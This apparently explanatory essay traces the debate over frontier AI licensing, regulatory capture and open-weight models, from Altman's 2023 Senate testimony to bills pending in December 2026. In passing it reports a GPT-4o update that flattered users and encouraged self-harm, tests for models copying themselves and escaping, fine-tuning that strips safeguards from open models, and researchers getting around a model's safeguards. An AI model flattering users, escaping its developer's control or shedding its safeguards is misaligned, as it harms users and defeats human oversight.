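# Regulatory capture and open-source developers' objections to frontier AI licensing

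## Frontier licences, open weights and regulatory capture

Frontier AI licensing is a proposal to require developers to get a government's permission before training or releasing a model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Supporters compare it to the licence needed to build a nuclear power plant. Opponents argue that it would keep out competitors for the benefit of the large AI companies that have asked for it. They worry most about its effect on developers who publish their models for anyone to download. The debate took its present form on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee.

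Senator John Kennedy asked each witness which rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman first proposed creating an agency to license all AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke a licence. He also wanted audits by outside experts and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that any licensing scheme could cover such a broad tool. Altman replied that he had future systems in mind, not the models of that day, as the field moved towards artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work).

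Altman also said explicitly that start-ups, independent researchers and the open-source community should face lighter rules, and that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. A burden that OpenAI could handle, he said, might be too much for a smaller company. But he based the licence requirement on a model's capability, whether or not its weights were open, so someone who wanted to publish the weights of a frontier model would have needed a licence like any other frontier developer. Much of the later dispute is about whether such a developer could ever meet the conditions.

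The other two witnesses did not fully back him. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, supported an agency but warned of regulatory capture, in which the rules achieve little but are so burdensome that "only the big players can do it". Christina Montgomery of IBM, an incumbent, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and did not think the technology needed its own agency, though she allowed that some tools might need a licence. Senator Josh Hawley thought agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and suggested letting injured people sue instead. The same week, Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for free markets, published *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*. "Moat" is business slang for whatever keeps rivals away from a company's customers.

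Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 with a different message. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript* that he and executives from Microsoft, the chip maker AMD and the computing company CoreWeave urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach. Fortune (2025) noted that he had earlier called for a licensing agency, but that the later hearing was about winning a global race.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

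A model turns an input, such as a question, into an output using a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers by showing the model many examples, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA explained in a 2024 report on open models. Training can be very expensive, but the result is a file, and anyone with that file, the code that runs it and enough hardware can use the model without its maker's involvement.

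Many leading companies keep that file on their own servers. Customers send requests through a website or an API, which lets one program call another, and never receive the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls this gives the company: it can monitor and limit use, spot unusual activity, cut off an abuser, improve the safeguards, or withdraw the model. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this to that copy.

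In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it published. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They put downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, at more than 3 million a month. Removing it from the site would make it harder to find, but existing copies would still work and people could keep sharing them.

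An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint publication by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Any later fix reaches only the users who choose to install it. Users can also undo the developer's safety work by fine-tuning the model, or training it a little further on new examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards.

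This contrast is a matter of degree. People also use prompts to get around the safeguards on hosted models, and NTIA points out that users of very large open models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, which makes legal demands easier to enforce than they are for a small model on a private machine. The developer's loss of control is also most of what users want from open weights. A hospital can run the model without sending patient records to another company. Speakers of a language that the developer neglected can adapt the model themselves, and a young firm can build a product without first paying for a frontier training run. Tse and colleagues count this last effect, which loosens a few firms' hold on the market, among the main benefits of openness. A rule against open release would therefore matter commercially to the companies that sell access to closed models.

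### Open weights and open-source AI

People often call any downloadable model "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, sets a stricter standard in version 1.0 of its AI definition. Users must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make this possible, the developer must publish the weights, the full code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

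Most well-known open models fall short of this. Meta's Llama is the standard example, for reasons that Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma give in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026). Meta kept the training data and training code private, required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to negotiate separate terms, and prohibited a list of uses. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model on far looser terms, which permit commercial use and any modification. Both are open-weight models. Nobel and colleagues consider permissively licensed weights necessary but not sufficient for a truly open model.

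The weights matter most in the licensing dispute, because control ends with their release, whatever else the developer publishes or withholds. The stricter definition still has some bearing. A developer who grants everyone the freedom to use a system for any purpose cannot also promise a regulator to prevent certain uses. (Software people also say "licence" for the copyright terms attached to a program. Here the word always means permission from a government.)

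### A ladder of rules

Disputants often call several quite different rules "licensing". The table sets them out from weakest to strongest.

| Rule | What the developer must do | What the government can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Keep promises that no statute requires | Nothing |
| Transparency rule | Publish safety plans, test results or incidents | Nothing, though it can penalise silence or false statements |
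| Registration | Tell a public body that a model or training run exists | Nothing, though it can penalise failure to register |
| Mandatory testing without a veto | Test the model, or let others test it, and hand over the results | Nothing, even after a bad result |
| Testing with power to block | Submit the model for testing before release | The release of a model that fails |
| Licence | Obtain permission before release, or even before training, and keep to its conditions | Any release or training without permission, and further activity if it withdraws the licence |

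Examples of most of these had been proposed or adopted by the summer of 2023. The White House secured voluntary commitments on AI risk that July (Crowell, *The Future is Here*, 2023). At the May hearing, its chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access, none of which requires a veto. Marcus asked for a safety review, modelled on US drug approval, before any release to something like 100 million people, and for an agency that could recall products. Senator Lindsey Graham wanted companies to need a licence from an agency that could put them out of business by revoking it. Altman agreed, and in his opening statement he had suggested licensing both the development and the release of powerful models.

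The big step on this ladder is giving the government the power to block a release. Below it, a developer who has done the paperwork may publish any model. Above it, the rules differ in what happens when the government does nothing. If an agency can only block releases, a developer may release a model unless officials object in time, whereas a licensing system makes the developer wait for approval. An understaffed agency would therefore let models through under the first system and delay them under the second. The difference narrows if the law forbids release until tests are complete, and a test that every model must pass is effectively a licence.

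Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator of the airwaves, from 2013 to 2017, opposes licensing in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). He calls a licence "an act of exclusion" because the law bars anyone without one from the activity. A licence also imposes duties on its holder, as when the English Parliament began licensing ale-houses in 1552 to curb disorder in them. Wheeler wants the duties without the exclusion, so he accepts two of the three parts of Altman's plan, the safety standards and a new agency to enforce them, but rejects the licence. He adds that President Biden's executive order on AI had already shown that a government can require companies to test their most powerful models for dangers without requiring licences.

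So a person can oppose licensing and still favour fairly strict regulation. Loose use of the word "licensing" hides this, and also blurs the line between licences and other rules that could exclude open models. Nobel and colleagues cite California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, when they write of "licensing and certification schemes" that open models could not satisfy, but their objection to the bill concerns duties to monitor and control a model after release. A rule can prevent open release without requiring a permit if it demands something that only a host can do. A proposal's label is therefore a poor guide to whom it would exclude, and this applies to the current bills described in the next section.

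### Compute thresholds

Each of these rules needs a way to decide which models it covers. The most common is a compute threshold, which applies the rule to models trained with more than a set amount of arithmetic. That amount is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers, whereas FLOP per second measures a computer's speed. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight per token of training text, where a token is a word or part of one. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would not cover that model. A model with ten times the weights and ten times the text would take a hundred times as much computation, 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the rule would cover it.

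Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that a compute threshold would be the easiest to set but perhaps not the best. He said it would have to fall as engineers found ways to get the same ability from less compute. He would have preferred a threshold based on capability, and offhand he suggested covering models that can change a person's beliefs or behaviour, or that could help create novel biological agents. Such capabilities are closer to what people fear, but nobody can test for them until a model has been built. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, so a licence to train relies on compute or a similar measure. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold exempts most small developers, but not a well-funded one that intends to publish its weights.

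### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A rule that helps incumbents, the companies already established when it arrives, is capture only if companies obtained the rule or bent its details to gain that advantage. Crash tests, for example, may cost a small carmaker more per car than a large one and still have been introduced to make cars safer. In 1971, the economist George Stigler developed a general theory of how industries obtain regulation for their own benefit.

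The witnesses and senators of 2023 had at least two versions of regulatory capture in mind. Marcus was talking about a rule that shuts out small companies from the day it takes effect. Hawley meant an agency that may start out independent and, over years, come under the control of the companies it oversees. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The history of who lobbied for which clause is relevant to Marcus's worry, and an agency's conduct long after its founding is relevant to Hawley's.

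Researchers can estimate what a rule costs large and small companies, but they mostly have to infer why anyone wanted it. Motives can also be mixed. Marcus, who distrusts the AI companies, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Altman's sincerity about the dangers was apparent to anyone sitting next to him. He may well be right, but a company can believe in a danger and still prefer the remedy that hurts its rivals most.

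### Four positions

Altman asked for licensing in his first Senate appearance and for light-touch regulation in his second. Nearly everyone in the dispute draws on this testimony.

Some critics hold that a licence would protect the companies that ask for it, by raising their competitors' costs more than their own.

Open-source and smaller developers object to what the rules require, whoever proposed them, because a developer who has published a model's weights cannot carry out duties that assume continuing control over the model.

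Supporters of licensing reply that the most capable models may be dangerous enough to require a licence, and that a rule is not necessarily wrong just because a company stands to gain from it.

Others agree that the companies capture policy but think they do it mainly by weakening, delaying or preventing rules.

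## What the licensing proposals require

Few of the US proposals since Altman's testimony would create a licence in the strict sense. Most would impose weaker rules, and some would not let officials stop a release.

### Proposals from 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors, some of them employed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper proposed safety standards for frontier models, duties to register and report, and a way to enforce both, such as licensing. The standards would cover risk assessment and outside scrutiny before release, and monitoring afterwards. The paper listed proliferation, the spread of a model after publication or theft, as one reason frontier AI is hard to regulate.

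That September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley released a short framework under which an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, like GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test before release, govern its data and report incidents. The framework kept Hawley's idea of letting injured people sue. It set no compute or revenue threshold, so it left open how small a developer could be and still need a licence.

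The same two senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. Developers could not deploy an advanced system until it met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The Department of Energy would run the tests, including red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. The bill itself, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), describes a more modest purpose, which is to give Congress data and lessons for later oversight. But the programme would work as a licence, because every advanced model would have to pass before deployment.

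### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It tells several departments to design a voluntary review with AI developers within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order sets no compute or revenue threshold. Developers can ask whether a model they are still building qualifies.

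If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. These partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, and the public launch may come later still. The White House had postponed a nearly identical order in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). That draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

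The order's best-known sentence, in section 3(c), states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. The inclusion of publishing makes clear that the order gives officials no power to require a permit for posting open weights online.

However, the sentence limits only what officials may base on that one section, and section 5 preserves the authority that departments already have under other laws. An agency with separate powers over a model could still use them, as the Commerce Department did within two weeks.

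### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law in the same week as the executive order. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviews the plan provision by provision. The plan's main requirement is that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's in-house group of AI testers, evaluate models before release. Companies would have to take part, which goes further than the order. But CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without a result.

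This proposal makes testing mandatory but doesn't include a veto. Khan points out that how much the testing achieves in practice depends on CAISI's staff and tools. CAISI also has no agreed method for measuring two of the dangers the blueprint names: loss of control over a model, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

The blueprint would also require companies to publish safety frameworks and reports, and large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. They could be liable for severe harms, and following the rules would not give them blanket protection. In return, federal law would displace state laws on the same risks. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism" because Congress would first copy the main features of laws in California, New York and Illinois. Khan warns that Congress could override working state laws years before the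 federal tests exist.

OpenAI says the rules should reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law", but its blueprint sets no threshold for which developers they would cover, so a start-up could not work out when they would apply to it. The evaluation could not stop anyone from publishing weights. However, OpenAI wants risk assessments and safeguards to fit the way a developer deploys a model, which could mean stricter expectations for weights that anyone can alter. The blueprint leaves this to whoever writes the standards.

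### Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework

Eight days later, Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude models, proposed a stronger set of powers. Its framework covers companies that develop models taking more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Anthropic's rule covers only developers that meet both a compute test and a money test, but some press reports replaced the "and" with "or". Suppose a start-up trains a model with 200 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens of text, which takes about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the rule of thumb in the previous section. This is well over the compute limit, but if the start-up earns $100 million and spends $300 million on research, the rule does not cover it. With "or", the rule would cover the start-up, and also a company that earned $600 million from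 products built on small models. As Anthropic wrote it, the rule therefore exempts small open-weight developers but covers one that exceeds the compute limit and has a billion-dollar research budget, even if it earns nothing from the weights it gives away.

Covered developers would have to test whether their models could contribute to biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, or automated research that could make those dangers worse. They would have to publish a safety framework, a risk report at least every six months, and a "system card" of test results with each major release. They would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. Within six months of the law's passage, they would have to start hiring an independent evaluator to read the unredacted reports and publish a review of them.

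Anthropic is less definite about how to stop a dangerous model, and offers a range of options for lawmakers to combine. Under the main one, an agency reads the published documents and looks for specific violations:

- The developer has not published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment, or the evaluator's, found a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with safeguards in place.

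The agency could then seek fines, or a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer had corrected the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict a model already in use. To limit these powers, Anthropic suggests that the agency might have to go to court for each remedy, with temporary orders in an emergency. The agency might also be allowed to act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. Another safeguard would require it to treat equally capable models alike.

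These options give the government power to block but do not create a licence, although a lawmaker could make that power broad enough to work like one. The framework does suggest exploring licences for the evaluators.

The duties on developers contain no separate rule for open weights. Unauthorised removal of a model's weights counts as a serious incident, but a developer's decision to publish them does not. Still, an open-weight developer might find the other provisions hard to satisfy. An evaluator has to judge the risk that remains with safeguards active, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove those safeguards. If the agency later ordered the developer to restrict access, the order would not affect copies already downloaded.

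### The Commerce Department's restriction

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department showed that it could halt a model without a new law by requiring Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), a commentary critical of both the company and the government, reports that the restriction also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It adds that the company disabled both models for everyone because it could not easily separate these users from others.

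The department did this through an "is-informed" letter requiring export licences for the models, according to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. Such a letter tells one company that a particular product now needs a licence, without changing the general rules. US export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the licence requirement covered that too. Mills calls this the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to a model's weights.

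The government acted after researchers found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic called the problem with Fable 5 narrow and said the same capability was already available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If Anthropic is right, the department stopped one company's product and left comparable ones on sale. Anthropic had asked for a rule against such unequal treatment in its framework, which was only days old at the time.

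Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI policy in 2025, argued that the United States already had an informal licensing regime, but one without consistent rules. The June episode supports much of this. A company that knows officials can stop its model with a letter has good reason to satisfy them first, yet it has no published standard to meet. Even someone who would prefer no licence at all might therefore find a formal one less arbitrary than current practice. But current practice is narrower than a licensing regime, because an export restriction does not forbid sales to Americans and a letter to one firm does not require other developers to ask permission.

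An order of this kind would probably prevent open-weight developers from releasing their models at all, because they cannot keep foreigners from downloading a publicly posted file. Anthropic, by contrast, could shut down its service and, in principle, reopen it to users whose nationality it had checked.

### From voluntary review to the September Accord

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that, after a meeting with top technology companies in early August, the White House planned to exempt lower-cost open models from the executive order's voluntary review. The exemption would help most developers who publish their weights, but "lower-cost" implies that a very expensive open model could still go through review.

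Two months later the government had still not published its framework. The unknowns listed in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) included which models the framework covered and who had been able to see it. Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, much as Ball had. An open-weight developer could hardly rely on an exemption whose wording was not public.

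Companies made further promises in the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply.

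These commitments do not require companies to wait for approval. But the companies made them to a government that had recently shut down two models, so their consent was probably not entirely free.

### Proposals in the autumn

Senators were meanwhile discussing a bill that would give the government formal power to block unsafe releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks in September between John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. Companies could challenge a decision to block a release in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would hold and had not published a text.

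In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown lawmakers. The company said the draft represented its June framework. As summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft looks tighter than the framework in several places. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's controls.

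Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk. The companies could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result. In June, Anthropic had suggested government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent. It had also said that Congress should not displace state laws without a rigorous federal regime, whereas the draft would displace some of them.

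The word "imminent" probably matters most. The June options included action against a model that posed a "significant" risk, which an agency might be able to show long before it could prove that disaster was imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. This assumes, as Ball did, that the government already has some power to stop one.

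### The bills pending in December 2026

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious frontier AI bills before Congress as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ mainly in who tests the models and whether a developer has to wait for an answer.

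Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. It is the most straightforward licensing proposal of the three, because a developer would need the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would test the models. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. If so, it might change less for a large company than the word "licence" suggests, because a statutory procedure would replace informal clearance.

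The SAFE AI Act would involve the government more directly. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft on 2 December, and it is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before deployment, including internal deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous, which comes close to requiring a licence.

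The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or how much goes into developing them, and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, but the Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. Under the earlier outline, these orders are for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

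Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It began as the Great American AI Act, a draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft's main duties fell on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and that violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that, unlike the equivalent state laws, the draft required revenue above $50 million even for the broader category of "frontier developer."

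Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It kept the tiered approach, with heavier duties for larger developers, and set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revision does not override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Independent organisations would evaluate the models and the government could block a dangerous one, but the bill has no binding federal safety standards, so developers might find it harder to predict what would lead to a block.

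### What the bills would mean for open weights

Hashim and colleagues focus their comparison on testing and blocking, and describe no exemption for open weights in any of the three bills. But the way each bill works would affect open release, whether or not the bill mentions it.

Under MONITOR, an open-weight developer could at least comply before publishing, because the weights would still be on its own servers while the regulator decided. But the regulator would have to treat the decision as final, so a cautious official might well ask for stronger evidence of safety before approving an open release.

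SAFE would pose the same problem at the testing stage, and its liability rules might add another. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If a court treated a copy modified by someone else as still the original developer's model, a developer that published weights could face claims over systems it no longer controlled. The risk would be much smaller if liability ended once someone else modified the model.

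FRONTIER's lighter rules would leave more room for open release, at least until the regulator used its power to block it. Under all three bills, officials would have a reason to act against open models before publication, when they would have less evidence than they might later have about a hosted model.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Whom it covers | What comes before release | Who decides | Power to block release | Effect on open weights |
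|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models or high-risk uses | A licence, with testing and risk management | Independent oversight body | Yes | Sets no size threshold to spare small developers |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Models with strong cyber capabilities | Voluntary access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | NSA director designates the models | None under the order | Creates no permit for publication; White House planned to exempt lower-cost open models |
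| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Frontier developers, with no stated threshold | Mandatory evaluation, with a deadline | CAISI evaluates | No | Cannot stop publication |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Developers above 10²⁵ FLOP *and* either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Tests and published results; regular independent evaluation | An agency, or a court at its request | Yes, under several options | Small developers fall outside; later restrictions cannot reach copies |
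| Commerce restriction, June 2026 | Two Anthropic models | An export licence for foreign access | Commerce Department | Yes, for foreign access | A similar order would in practice prevent publication |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Companies that signed | No approval; outside auditors by 31 December | Companies, with White House deadlines | No | Does not stop publication |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Frontier developers | Periodic independent evaluation | Commerce Department | Only for an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | A block after release cannot reach copies |
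| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Developers of advanced models | Independent testing and government approval | New Commerce regulator | Yes; release requires approval | Developer needs approval before publishing |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Frontier developers | Government testing against federal standards | CAISI and the Commerce Secretary | Yes, with early emergency powers | Standards apply before publication; liability may follow copies |
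| Revised FRONTIER Act, December 2026 | Frontier developers | Independent evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | New Commerce regulator | Yes | Fewer conditions, but a late block cannot reach copies |

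## The case that licensing protects the firms that ask for it

AI companies wrote three of the ten proposals compared above. Critics find this suspicious because companies seldom ask for rules that would hurt them. Economists have tried for more than fifty years to explain why a company would ask for regulation, and the critics draw on that work, often without naming it.

### Why an industry might want regulation

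George Stigler's 1971 paper, *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, treats regulation as something politicians supply to industries in exchange for votes and campaign money. His best-known conclusion is that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He listed four things an industry might want from government: cash, control over the entry of new competitors, power over substitute and complementary products, and fixed prices.

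Stigler thought established firms would usually rather have the government control entry to their industry than give them cash. A subsidy attracts newcomers, who take a share of it. If the government keeps newcomers out, the established firms keep their profits, and the cost never appears in a public budget.

One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-haul freight. States tended to set lower limits where the average rail journey was short, which made trucks a bigger threat, and higher limits where there were many farm trucks. The limits seem to have depended on the strength of the railway and farm lobbies.

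Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) offers a reason why industries can win favorable rules even though voters outnumber them. If a rule moves $100 million a year from ten million customers to four companies, each company gains $25 million and has good reason to hire lobbyists, while each customer loses $10 and will probably never hear of the rule. Future competitors are worse off still, because they cannot lobby before they exist. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the law professor Dickinson applies Stigler and Olson to technology and expects firms like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to restrain them. He would mostly leave AI to general law, under which injured people can sue.

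Sam Peltzman refined the theory in 1976, arguing that politicians give an industry only part of what it wants because giving it everything would lose them the support of the industry's customers. On this view, a law that makes some concessions to consumers or small firms may still mostly serve the incumbents.

A rule can protect the firms that ask for it even when its supporters are sincere. In a 1983 article, Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked as a regulator, described American laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons, while bootleggers liked them because they shut down legal competition for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the two groups never had to meet. Yandle advised looking closely at the form of a rule, because an industry that accepts the goal will still push for the version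 that protects it from competitors. In AI, the safety researchers would be the Baptists and the large companies the bootleggers, though the same person may be both.

### How a rule can help a company that has to obey it

A licensing requirement can be profitable for a company even though the company must also pay for a licence. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, explains how. If a rule raises competitors' costs, they sell less or charge more, which lets the company charge more as well. The company gains if its price rises by more than its own cost per unit. Unlike selling below cost to ruin rivals, this strategy doesn't require the company to lose money first, and it can be profitable even if the rivals stay in business.

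This example and its numbers are invented. Four start-ups each have $20 million from investors. Training a model costs $12 million, and staff and computers cost $1 million a month, so after training each has eight months to find customers. The government then introduces a licence. Tests, auditors and lawyers cost $3 million per model, and approval takes five months, which adds $5 million for staff and computers. Each start-up has therefore spent its entire $20 million by launch day.

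The start-ups differ in how much they expect to earn after launch, net of running costs. The table shows their expected profit in millions of dollars if the regulator requires no licence, if it requires one, and if it requires one but refuses one application in four.

| Start-up | Expected earnings after launch | Profit without a licence | Profit with a licence | Profit if one application in four fails |
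|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 4 | −4 | −8 |
| B | 19 | 7 | −1 | −5.75 |
| C | 27 | 15 | 7 | 0.25 |
| D | 60 | 48 | 40 | 25 |

All four go ahead if no licence is required. A licensing requirement keeps A and B out because they would expect to lose money. C would still make a profit if approval were certain, but few investors would risk $20 million for an expected gain of $250,000, so it probably stays out too. Only D launches, and it has to raise more money to get through its first months.

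An incumbent with $5 billion in yearly revenue would pay the same $3 million. The five-month delay would cost it perhaps $30 million in new sales, because its customers would keep paying for the old model in the meantime. The total, $33 million, is less than 1% of its revenue. If each start-up on the market would have forced it to cut prices by 1%, or $50 million a year, then with three of them gone it would keep $150 million and end the first year $117 million ahead.

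The result depends heavily on the numbers. If each start-up would have pushed prices down by only 0.2%, keeping three of them out saves the incumbent $30 million, which is less than the $33 million the licence costs it. An exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue matters even more, because all four start-ups would then launch and the incumbent would pay for the licence without keeping any of them out.

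A threshold based only on the model protects newcomers less reliably. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the frontier keeps moving, so a threshold that covers only the leaders today will later cover smaller firms that may not be able to comply. He would rather regulate companies than models.

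The licence could still be a good idea even if the incumbent profits from it. If it prevented $500 million a year in expected damage, the public might be better off even after paying higher prices and losing three products.

### The charge against the AI companies

Critics began making this argument about AI within months of Altman's testimony. In September 2023 the venture capitalist Bill Gurley gave a talk called *2,851 Miles*, after the distance between Silicon Valley and Washington. His slogan was that regulation is the friend of the incumbent. He quoted Stigler, went through cases from telecommunications and health records, and warned that the same thing could happen in AI.

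The next month Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source and were stirring up fear of human extinction. He was particularly opposed to licensing. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of attempting regulatory capture. He predicted that if the three men succeeded, a few companies would control AI.

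These accusers had interests of their own. LeCun worked for Meta, which published the weights of its main models at the time and would have been hurt by a rule against open release. Gurley had made his career investing in start-ups. Their interests don't make them wrong, but anyone who dismisses Altman's argument because OpenAI stands to gain should treat theirs the same way. Their opposition also weakens one part of the theory. In Olson's account, the losers are scattered and unaware, but a frontier licence has rich, well-organised opponents.

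In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was harming start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported a California transparency law that exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that start-ups were among its most important customers. This is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, but it is less relevant to rivals large enough for the law to cover.

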